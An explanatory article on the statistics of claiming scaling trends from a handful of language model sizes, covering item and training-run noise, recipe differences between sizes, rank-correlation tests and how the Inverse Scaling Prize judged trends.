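# Statistical standards for claiming a scaling trend from a few model sizes

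## What does a claim of a scaling trend assert?

A scaling trend is a relation between the size of an AI model and its score on some test. Developers of language models usually publish several models of different sizes under one name. Researchers test each model, plot score against size, and describe whether the score rises with size, falls, or changes direction partway. People use these descriptions to guess how larger models will behave, and when larger models do worse on a test, they often take it as a warning about how developers train models.

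Most scaling plots have only four to eight points, each a noisy measurement, and the developer has usually trained each model only once. Statistics has methods for such small, noisy samples, but which one fits depends on what the researcher means by "the score falls with scale", which can mean several quite different things.

### Model families and the size axis

Size normally means the number of parameters, which are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. A model family is a group of models of several sizes that a developer releases under one name and trains in broadly the same way. A model size is one fully trained member of the family, and it supplies one point on the plot. Developers also save snapshots of a model during training, called intermediate checkpoints. Eight checkpoints of one model do not count as eight model sizes, because they all come from the same training run.

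The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. For example, the step from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters is as long as the step from 10 billion to 100 billion. On a linear axis, all the models except the largest would be crowded together near the left edge.

Parameter count is one of several measures of scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists computation, parameters and training data as the main factors, and says that no single proxy captures all of them. The choice of measure can change a plot considerably. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied Google's PaLM family and added a 1-billion-parameter model trained on only 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The next model up has eight times as many parameters but used about 150 times as much training computation,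 according to estimates in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023).

Even the order of the points can depend on how size is measured. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 models that handle both images and text, and one of their largest reversals comes from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family. On a jigsaw task of 150 questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 84 per cent and the 30-billion model 60 per cent. But the 30-billion model is a mixture of experts, which runs only a fraction of its parameters on any given input, in this case about 3 billion. The score therefore falls with size if the two models are ordered by total parameters, as Saxena and colleagues order them, but rises if they are ordered by active parameters. When the researchers kept only pairs of ordinary "dense" models, 193 of their 375 reversals remained, including one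 on the same jigsaw task, where the 4-billion model beat the dense 32-billion model by 22 points.

Studies cover so few sizes mostly because training language models takes a lot of computing power. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) needed about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips for each training run of BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards. They note that most researchers therefore work with whatever models developers have released. The four families in the study by Saxena and colleagues have eight, six, three and two sizes. Closed models rarely add usable sizes, since their developers seldom publish parameter counts. Large models also take a lot of computing power to run. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used the Qwen3 family for its smooth spread of six dense sizes from 0.6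 to 32 billion parameters, but the available hardware made experiments at 32 billion difficult.

### Four shapes and four claims

This section's running example is a hypothetical family of five models and a test of 500 questions. The model sizes are close enough to equally spaced on a logarithmic axis to be treated that way, with two steps per tenfold increase.

| Parameters (billions) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
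|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (per cent) | 62 | 60 | 57 | 58 | 53 |
| Correct answers out of 500 | 310 | 300 | 285 | 290 | 265 |

Researchers have names for four shapes of scaling trend. In positive scaling the score rises with scale, and in inverse scaling it falls. In U-shaped scaling the score falls and then rises, and in inverted-U scaling it rises and then falls. It is easier to apply these names to plotted points than to justify them for the underlying trend. When Wei and colleagues had the PaLM models write out their reasoning on one task, they described the result as an inverted U because the largest of four models scored slightly below the second largest. The dip's presence in the plot doesn't settle whether it reflects a real difference between the models or noise.

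For now, a model's true score means the accuracy it would have on an endless supply of similar questions. Most people would call the running example inverse scaling, and that could mean any of four things about the true scores.

The most modest claim is that the ends differ, so that the 10-billion model is truly worse than the 0.1-billion model. This implies nothing about the sizes between them, which could all be better than both. Saxena and colleagues use a similar claim, defining inverse scaling as lower accuracy for the larger of any two models in a family. They count a case when the two models share at least 20 questions and the smaller one answers at least five more of them correctly. This definition is usable, but it doesn't describe how accuracy changes across the full range of sizes. Among the 171 combinations of family and question type with at least one such case, 87 per cent had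 accuracy that both rose and fell as size increased.

A direction claim is that scores tend to fall, or tend to rise, over the range tested. It uses all five points and allows for exceptions. One way to express the tendency is the slope of the best-fitting straight line, which for the running example is −2 points per step, or −4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. A direction claim can hold even when the first and last scores are equal. For example, scores of 60, 70, 60, 50 and 60 also have a slope of −2.

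The every-step claim is much more demanding, because it asserts that the true score falls from each model size to the next. In the running example, accuracy rises from 57 to 58 per cent between 1 and 3 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence against the claim because noise can easily produce a difference of five correct answers out of 500. People more often forget that five scores falling in order would not establish the claim either. It would still need evidence for each of the four steps, some of which are only two or three points.

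Finally, a researcher may claim a specific curve that continues beyond the data. The best line through the running example is

accuracy = 58 − 4 × log₁₀(parameters in billions),

which gives 62, 60, 58, 56 and 54 per cent at the five sizes and predicts 50 per cent at 100 billion. The line misses no observed score by more than two points. The trouble is that many other curves fit about as well and go somewhere else at 100 billion, including curves that turn upwards. This has happened in practice: on more than half of the tasks that Wei and colleagues took from an earlier contest, a decline turned back up when they tested larger PaLM models.

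### Which models the claim is about

The claim in the running example is that scores tend to fall as models get larger. On the narrowest reading, this applies only to the five released models, and means that the larger ones would tend to get fewer right on further questions of the same kind. Someone choosing which of the five to install needs to know only this. The uncertainty comes from item noise, which arises because a test contains a finite sample of questions. A longer test reduces this noise.

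Scientific papers are usually meant to support claims about the recipe, such as whether the scores would fall again if the developer retrained all five models with different random starting values and the training data in a different order. Sellam and colleagues call the single trained model an "artifact" and the recipe that produced it a "procedure", and they trained 25 copies of BERT so that researchers could tell the two apart. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the copies, but it beat all 25 on a test of spotting duplicate questions and did worse than they did on a reading-comprehension test. Sellam and colleagues point out that small differences in the training set-up may explain part of the discrepancy, but anyone who had only the original could not have seen it. For a claim about the recipe, the true score at each size is an average over possible training runs,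 and adding test questions is not a substitute for a second run.

The broadest claim is about scale in general, as in "larger language models are worse at this". Random variation is only part of the problem for such a claim, because developers change other things along with size. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) reports that it trained the smaller Qwen3 models partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, while the flagship models went through several stages of reinforcement learning. Google describes its Gemma 4 family as spanning four distinct architectures for different hardware. Saxena and colleagues list further possible differences within the families they tested, including training data and the component that processes images. If the score drops between two such models, size or any of these other differences could be the cause, and even a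 very small p-value doesn't rule out the other differences.

Agreement between model families is better evidence. Saxena and colleagues found 13 question types on which at least three of their four families had a reversal. But four families are a small sample, and developers borrow data and methods from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experiments would be.

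### Testing vocabulary

A significance test starts with a null hypothesis, which the researcher hopes to reject. For a claim about direction, the natural null hypothesis is that size makes no difference to the true score. The five models in the running example form ten pairs, and the larger model has the lower score in nine of them. If size makes no difference and the noise is alike at every size, all 120 possible orders of the five scores are equally likely. The larger model scores lower in all ten pairs in one of these orders, and in nine pairs in four of them. The chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one is therefore 5/120, or 0.042. This is the p-value. It is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

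That calculation is one-sided because it counts only falls as surprising. A two-sided test also counts the five orders with nine or ten rising pairs, which doubles the p-value to 0.083. The usual convention is to reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05, so the same five numbers lead to rejection under the one-sided test but not the two-sided test. The one-sided test is fair if the researcher committed to a direction before seeing the scores. Sellam and colleagues recommend it for the common case in which someone proposes an improvement to a model. The null hypothesis is then δ ≤ 0, where δ is the true gain, and only a gain counts against it. A researcher who would have reported either a rise or a fall needs the two-sided test.

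A test can wrongly find a trend or miss a real one. The false-positive rate is how often a test rejects a null hypothesis that is true, and the 0.05 threshold is meant to keep it at or below 5 per cent. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the trend is real, and it can be very low with few model sizes. Four scores can be ordered in 24 ways, only one of which is a perfect decline, so the two-sided p-value from the pair count can never be lower than 2/24, or 0.083. The test therefore has zero power at the 0.05 level, however steep the true decline. A non-significant result from four models may mean very little, and it does not establish that the score is flat.

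### How the Inverse Scaling Prize judged a trend

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse, is the best-documented attempt to decide what counts as inverse scaling, though it used none of the terms above. *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize* described the phenomenon as a scaling law in the opposite direction, behaviour that "gets predictably worse as models scale". The word "predictably" makes this close to the claim of a specific curve.

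The rubric required less than this. McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2023 that one criterion was how "straight and steep" the trend was on publicly available models. A flat or "very bumpy" plot earned no prize. An "approximately monotonic" decline was enough for acceptance, and the grand prize required a "strictly monotonic" one. Reviewers scored submissions from 1 to 5 on each of several dimensions, and the organisers used those reviews to make their decisions, with no significance threshold. In the terms used above, acceptance required a direction claim that looked right to experienced reviewers, while the grand prize required the plotted scores to fall at every step, which is weaker than an every-step claim about true scores. Nobody won the grand prize, mainly because the tasks did not sufficiently demonstrate real-world consequences.

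The reviewers were looking at plots like these:

| Family | Developer | Model sizes | Range of parameters | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 4 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | 12 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 4 | 350 million to 175 billion | 500 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 4 | 400 million to 70 billion | 175 |
| PaLM | Google | 4 | 1 to 540 billion | 540 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 6 | 44 million to 280 billion | 6,400 |
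| Anthropic's pretrained models | Anthropic | 8 | 1.6 million to 51.5 billion | 32,000 |
| OPT | Meta | 9 | 125 million to 175 billion | 1,400 |

The PaLM results arrived after the contest had closed. Contestants had to submit a plot for GPT-3, which has four unevenly spaced model sizes. The largest model is 26 times the size of the second largest, while the other two gaps are factors of 4 and 5. Any GPT-3 trend therefore depends heavily on the largest model.

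Each task needed at least 300 questions, and the organisers recommended about 1,000. They based these figures on how many questions were needed to show clearly GPT-3's steady improvement on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. A weaker trend would need more questions. The 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions, included one with exactly 300 questions and another with 20,897.

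The organisers ran submissions on private model families to detect tasks tuned to the quirks of GPT-3, and the rubric gave credit for inverse scaling in several families. These measures tested the broadest claim, about scale in general, and were arguably the strongest part of the design.

The claims about the winning tasks still differed in strength, though they shared one label. For Memo Trap, which asks a model to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, McKenzie and colleagues report that performance fell with each increase in size in most model families. For Redefine, which gives familiar symbols new meanings, they concede some noise and report that the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest, a claim about only the two ends of the size range.

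Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, later tested ten of the winning tasks on a family outside the contest, the eight Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They regressed accuracy on the logarithms of model size and amount of training data, using eight snapshots of each model. Larger models did significantly worse on three tasks and significantly better on one, and size had no significant effect on the other six. Those six null results are weak evidence against the Prize's verdicts, since some of the declines in the contest began only near the top of Pythia's size range. The significant results also warrant some caution, because the regression treats 64 snapshots of eight training runs as 64 separate observations. Michaelov and Bergen warn that individual models may have idiosyncrasies that another model of the same size, trained on the same amount of data,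 would not share.

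## How noisy is each point on a scaling plot?

If a researcher repeated the running example with new questions, reworded prompts and five newly trained models, all five scores would probably change. Each plotted score is a true value plus several errors. When the errors are independent, their variances add. A variance is the square of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

| Source of error | What changes between repetitions | What reduces it |
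|---|---|---|
| Items | The questions on the test | More questions |
| Answer sampling | The model's random choice of words | More answers per question, or more questions |
| Prompt and format | The wording, and how the model must answer | More prompts and formats |
| Training run | Random starting values, order of the data | More runs at each size |
| Recipe | Data, architecture or post-training at one size | The same recipe at every size |

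### Item noise and answer sampling

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation it would have over many repetitions of the test. For an accuracy p on n independent questions it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 58 per cent, the average of the five scores in the running example, this gives:

| Questions | Standard error (points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.8 | ± 5.6 |
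| 500 | 2.2 | ± 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ± 3.1 |

The formula gives nearly the same result for any score between 40 and 60 per cent, so the error is about 2.2 points for all five models. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. The Inverse Scaling Prize's minimum was 300 questions. With that many, a score of 58 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy from about 52 to 64 per cent.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this from the choice of questions:

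variance of the score = (question variance + answer variance)/n.

Question variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, and answer variance is the average randomness of a single attempt. If the model answers each question once, p(1 − p)/n already includes both, so adding sampling noise would count it twice. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the answer variance. For example, if the chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 1, question variance is 1/12 and answer variance is 1/6. Averaging two answers per question then removes a third of the total variance, four answers remove half, and no number of answers removes more than two thirds.

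Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always gives its most likely answer, does not reduce the total variance in Miller's true-or-false example. It raises question variance from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the previous total, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

This noise is very large on very short tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on contests of 30 and 40 questions. Independent answers to 30 questions cannot give a standard deviation much above 9 points, so the top of that range is odd. Even a standard deviation of 9 points would be as large as the whole decline in the running example.

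### Differences between models on the same questions

A trend depends on differences between scores. If two models answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is 3.1 points for the smallest and largest models in the running example.

Researchers normally give every model the same questions, however. An easy batch then lifts both scores, and subtraction cancels the shared luck. Suppose the 0.1-billion and 10-billion models both get the same 225 questions right. The small model has 310 correct answers in all, so it alone is right on 85 questions, and the large model alone is right on 40. Each of the 85 counts +1 towards the difference, each of the 40 counts −1, and the remaining 375 count nothing. With b and c for the two kinds of disagreement,

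standard error of the difference = √((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/√n,

which is 2.2 points here instead of 3.1. The general formula is

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B,

where r is the correlation between the two models' right and wrong answers, 0.5 in this case. When the two standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − r. (Miller works an example with r = 0.5 and gets a saving of a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

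Pairing can change whether a difference is statistically significant. The fall from 58 to 53 per cent between 3 and 10 billion parameters is 1.6 standard errors without pairing and 2.3 with it, so the two-sided p-value drops from 0.11 to 0.02. Pairing helps less if the two models tend to miss different questions, and if their scores are negatively correlated, it increases the standard error. The correlation r cannot be calculated from published accuracies alone, so a paired comparison needs the models' answers to individual questions.

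Separate error bars on a scaling plot therefore make its trend look less certain than it is, at least with respect to item noise. If r is 0.5 for every pair of models, the slope of −2 points per step has a standard error of 0.5, which puts it four standard errors from zero. This is far stronger evidence than the two-sided p-value of 0.083 from counting pairs, because it uses the number of questions behind each score, but it supports a claim about only these five trained models.

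### Related questions and small tests

The formulas so far assume independent questions. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, or by filling one template with different names and numbers. A model that misreads the passage may get all of its questions wrong. For groups of m questions, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

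where ρ is the correlation between scores on questions from the same group. If the 500 questions in the running example came from 50 templates with ten versions each, and ρ were 0.3, the factor would be 3.7. The test would be worth about 135 independent questions, and the standard error would be 4.2 points instead of 2.2.

The effect of grouping varies widely between tests. Using Anthropic models, Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from a large pool. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95 per cent confidence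 intervals contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, problems from the same code repository were much less alike, and taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

The interval of ± 1.96 standard errors is also less reliable on small tests, because it relies on the normal distribution, which describes an average well only when n is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that with 100 questions, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time. The formula breaks down when accuracy is near 0 or 100 per cent. For example, a model that gets 20 out of 20 right has an estimated standard error of zero, which implies certainty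 about its true accuracy.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 20 out of 20, Wilson gives 84 to 100 per cent. For the 10-billion model's 265 out of 500, it gives 48.6 to 57.3 per cent, almost the same as the normal formula, so the simpler normal formula is adequate for the running example. For small tests with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's grouped standard errors were also inadequate, and that only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked at every sample size they tried.

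### Prompts and answer formats

Using one prompt for every model gives a sample of one prompt, however many questions follow it. The trend survives if that prompt lowers all the scores equally, but the prompt can also hurt some model sizes more than others. Many multiple-choice tests ask for the letter of the correct option. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that their models of up to 1 billion parameters did no better than chance in this format, so they also scored each model by which answer text it assigned the highest probability. A plot of the letter scores alone could show a flat line and then a jump simply because the larger models could answer with a letter.

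Question format also affects random noise. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that turning multiple-choice questions into text to complete often reduced variance for models of around 7 billion parameters.

### What happens when developers train the same model again

Run noise is harder to measure because each repetition requires another training run. Researchers repeat the run with different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the model's starting values, the order of its training data, or both.

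*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) retrained each of the five smallest Pythia models (14 million to 410 million parameters) with nine new random seeds, making ten runs per size including the originals. Accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, and larger models beat smaller ones except on tests where every size scored at chance. But two of the 50 runs ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked and whose performance had suddenly dropped. Someone who picked one of the ten runs at that size at random would have had a one-in-five chance of getting a damaged model, and could have plotted a downturn at the largest size that was unrelated to scale.

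Runs with similar accuracy also gave different answers, agreeing at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models that disagree on many questions will score differently on a finite test even if their true scores are equal, so some of what seed studies report as run noise comes from the choice of test questions. With 500 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between runs in which questions they get right, this alone produces a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs.

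Two studies suggest that scores averaged over many tests are fairly steady across seeds, and steadier than scores on single tests. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of general tests. On one grammar test, the same models' scores spread over 1.6 points, and the training method under study appeared harmful with one seed and helpful with another. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds across more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and experimental set-up. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on its learning score, but the gap was at least 0.16 in a tenth of the combinations. Gaps tended to be larger for phenomena with lower accuracy.

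Later stages of training also add noise between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model repeatedly, changing only the seed. The scores varied by about twice the ± 3.4 points they expected from the choice of 1,000 questions. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents post-trained a 4-billion-parameter model. The reported standard deviations across three seeds are mostly between 1 and 3 points but reach 5.6 in mathematics and 6.9 in coding. Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the 95 per cent interval extends from about half the estimate to six times it.

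Researchers also cannot assume that the noise is the same at every size, although the pair-counting test depends on it. *ReScraper* (2026) trained five seeds of a 400-million-parameter model on each of two data sets but, because of the cost, measured seed noise at no larger size, which it describes as common practice. Heineman and colleagues measured a related quantity, the variation between a model's last 30 checkpoints, at four sizes. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, this variation fell from 15 per cent of the average score at 1.5 billion parameters to 2 per cent at 32 billion, but on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, it barely changed.

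### Random scaling

An average and a standard deviation describe the variation between runs well only if the runs cluster around one typical score. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that for some skills the runs form two clusters, one of successes and one of failures. They argue that many sudden jumps in scaling plots appear because the run at one size happened to fail and the run at the next size happened to succeed.

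In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers with 200 seeds at each size, varying the number of layers and the width of the layers separately. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs failed on almost every problem while others did well. The most common score jumped abruptly at a certain size, but the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A plot that followed one seed through all the sizes could show a sudden jump or a steady rise. Keeping the seed fixed doesn't control for anything, because the same seed produces unrelated starting values in models of different sizes.

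One sharp change was real, in that no run succeeded below a minimum size and a distinct group of successful runs appeared just above it. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum, so a study with one run per size would probably have overestimated it.

Zhao and colleagues trained four-layer models on a counting task, with 250 seeds at each of eight widths. Given two numbers, such as 5 and 9, each model had to write out every number from the first to the second. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and test sequences had 60. Average accuracy fell as the models got wider and then rose again. Among successful runs, defined as those with at least 50 per cent accuracy, accuracy improved with each increase in width. The overall average fell because fewer runs succeeded at the middle widths.

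Some invented numbers show how this works, with failed runs scoring zero:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds (per cent) | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Accuracy of successful runs (per cent) | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Average over all runs (per cent) | 72 | 42.5 | 81 |

The true average score is U-shaped as model size increases, even though successful runs don't get worse with size. If a researcher trains each size once, there is a 40 per cent chance that all three runs succeed, which would look like steady improvement. There is also a 40 per cent chance that only the medium model fails, which would produce a deep U. For a claim about the recipe, the true score is the average over runs, which is 42.5 at the medium size, but hardly any single run at that size would score near it.

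The evidence from language models is less direct, because training hundreds of large ones is too expensive. Zhao and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained each model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They repeated this 80 times per mixture. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the data, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a group that scored near zero, which failed to answer in the required format, and a group that scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored in or near the upper group's range. The split persisted when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, so it was not caused by scoring each answer as either right or wrong.

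In a third experiment, on forming English questions, scores varied more among the larger models. Three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent, while most six-layer models scored 100 and some scored 0.

These findings are compatible with those of *PolyPythias*, which found less variation between training runs. Zhao and colleagues chose skills at the edge of what their models could learn and tested them on material unlike the training data, whereas van der Wal and colleagues mostly used standard tests. Tasks designed to expose odd behaviour may well be more like the unstable ones Zhao and colleagues used. We don't know whether variation between runs also caused the U-shapes that Wei and colleagues found with PaLM, because finding out would take many training runs of that size.

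### One run per size

With a single run at each size, the observed score is

score = trend + departure from the trend + run noise + item noise.

We can estimate the item noise from the number of questions, but the departure and the run noise appear in the plot only as a sum. In the running example, the 3-billion model is two points above the best straight line. The recipe might reliably do better at that size, or this run might have been lucky. Training a second 3-billion model would help distinguish these explanations.

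The scatter around the line is little help in estimating run noise. In the running example its standard deviation is 1.4 points, but fitting a line to five points leaves only three degrees of freedom, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.8 to 5.3 points, even assuming the true trend is straight. Although 1.4 points is slightly less than item noise alone would produce if r is 0.5, it therefore doesn't show that run noise is negligible.

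The claim about the trend's direction depends heavily on how large the run noise is. With item noise alone, the slope had a standard error of 0.5 points per step. Run noise with a standard deviation of 2 points raises this to 0.8, and the slope of −2 is still 2.5 standard errors from zero. Run noise of 4 points raises it to 1.4, and the 95 per cent interval then includes zero. Adding questions reduces only item noise. With run noise of 2 points, ten times as many questions would cut the total error of a single score from 3.0 to 2.1 points, and no number of questions could bring it below 2.

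Heineman and colleagues propose using the variation between a run's final checkpoints as a substitute for repeated runs. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between final checkpoints also varied more between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation). Checkpoints can therefore identify noisy benchmarks without extra training, but they give a weaker error bar for a particular model, because all the checkpoints of one run share the same starting values and data order. If a run failed to learn a skill, its last 30 checkpoints could still have similar scores.

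### Different recipes at different sizes

Repeating a run with the same recipe does not correct for differences in recipe between model sizes. If the 10-billion-parameter model had different post-training that lowered its score by three points, every copy trained that way would tend to score three points lower. Adding more questions or seeds would not remove this error.

Effects of this kind can be as large as the trends that researchers study. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, post-training by one AI agent raised the 4-billion-parameter base model's average coding score from 65 to 71 per cent and lowered its mathematics score from 65 to 59 per cent. Each change is 6 points, compared with a total decline of 9 points in the running example. Developers also change training methods and architectures within a family, as Alibaba's description of Qwen3 and Google's description of Gemma 4 show.

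In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. They estimated that about 9 per cent of the variance in scores was associated with who had contributed the model, a label that stands in for many unrecorded differences in training. They also tested how well a single slope of score against size described the whole collection. Its reliability was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that slopes varied between benchmarks, contributors and types of model almost as much as the average slope differed from zero. A general ability factor, estimated from the pattern of answers across all the benchmarks, had a much more stable relation to size, with a reliability of 0.97.

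A leaderboard mixes the work of many developers, so recipes within one family should differ less than this. Many of its entries are modified copies of the same few base models, and Hardy and colleagues warn that treating them as independent makes results look too precise. Recipe error can't be estimated from a single family with five sizes, since each size has only one recipe. Developers can remove the problem by training every size in the same way, as the Pythia developers did in using the same data for every size.

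## How often do four to eight points form a pattern by chance?

The amount of run noise is usually unknown, but we can calculate the chance of a pattern without it by counting orderings. If model size has no effect and the noise has the same distribution at every size, all orderings of the scores are equally likely, whether the noise is one point or ten. The chance of a pattern is then the number of orderings that show it divided by the total number of orderings.

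A set of n different scores has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings, and only one of them falls at every step. With pure noise, a plot of four sizes therefore shows a perfect decline one time in 24, and a plot of five sizes one time in 120.

### Counting the shapes

The lowest of the n scores must be the bottom of the U, and each of the other n − 1 scores goes to its left or right. These choices determine the whole ordering, because scores must fall towards the bottom on the left and rise away from it on the right, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible orderings. Two of them, the perfect rise and the perfect fall, have all the other scores on one side. The remaining 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2 are U-shaped. Turning the plot upside down turns each U into an inverted U, so there are equally many of those.

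| Model sizes | Orderings | Perfect rise or fall | U-shaped | Inverted U | Share with one of the four shapes (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 58 |
| 5 | 120 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 25 |
| 6 | 720 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 2 | 62 | 62 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 2 | 126 | 126 | 0.6 |

With four sizes, noise alone is more likely than not to produce a steady rise, a steady fall, a U or an inverted U. With three sizes, it always produces one of these. Noise makes a quarter of four-point plots U-shaped, and one arm of the U is always a single point. With five points, 8 of the 14 possible U-shaped orderings also have a single-point arm. Formal tests for U-shapes therefore require more than a lowest score between the two ends.

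The orderings outside the table zigzag. Ma (2011), in *An explicit formula for the number of permutations*, says that an ordering changes direction wherever a value is higher than both its neighbours or lower than both. Among any three values in random order, the middle one is the highest or the lowest two times in three, so five noisy points change direction twice on average. The full counts come from a rule that the French mathematician Désiré André found in the nineteenth century. If D(n, c) is the number of orderings of n values with c changes of direction, then

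D(n, c) = (c + 1) D(n − 1, c) + 2D(n − 1, c − 1) + (n − c − 1) D(n − 1, c − 2).

*A059427*, an entry in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists how many orderings have each number of changes of direction. For five values, 2 orderings have no changes, 28 have one, 58 have two and 32 have three. Accuracy in the running example falls to 57, rises to 58 and falls again. That is two changes, the most common outcome for noise, so the evidence for a decline comes from the number of pairs in which the larger model scores lower, not from the shape.

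### Rank correlations and their exact p-values

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), turns the pair count into a number between −1 and 1:

τ = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is the probability that the two rankings agree on the order of a randomly chosen pair of points, minus the probability that they disagree (Abdi, 2007, *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*). The running example has one rising pair and nine falling ones, so τ is −0.8.

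Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho), uses the distance between ranks. If d is the difference between a model's rank by size and its rank by score,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

This gives −0.9 for the running example. The Spearman version applied to an ordered series is also called the Daniels test, according to the manual page for *nptrend*, a trend command in the statistics package Stata.

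An exact p-value comes from calculating the coefficient for every possible ordering and counting those at least as extreme as the observed one. Lane, in *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)*, works through the mirror image of the running example, five values that rise except for one swap of neighbours. The p-values are the same as for the pair count, 5/120 one-sided and 10/120 two-sided. Both coefficients reach their smallest p-value when the order is perfect:

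| Model sizes | Pairs | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p | Pairs that may go the wrong way at two-sided 5 per cent (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.042 | 0.083 | Not attainable |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0083 | 0.017 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 1 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 5 |

Published tables of critical values agree, but some are easy to misread. In the column for a two-sided 5 per cent test, the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall's Rank Correlation Coefficient τ̂* and *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* both have a dash for four values and a critical value of 1 for five. Abdi's table gives a 5 per cent cut-off of 0.8 for five values, which the running example just reaches, but that cut-off is one-sided.

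A rise across four model sizes with one pair out of order is weak evidence of a trend, even on a one-sided test. In an example from Abdi, two experts rank four wines and agree on every pair but one. That gives a τ of 0.67, which looks high, and a one-sided p-value of 4/24, or 0.17. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports the same pattern in four GPT-2 models. It measured how closely a word's surprisal tracks the novelty of a metaphor, and on one data set the correlations from the smallest model to the largest were 0.511, 0.586, 0.629 and 0.587. The paper describes this as a rise with "a single minor exception", but the values also fit an inverted U. These four points add little to the paper's claim of a rise, which other model families and a second data set support.

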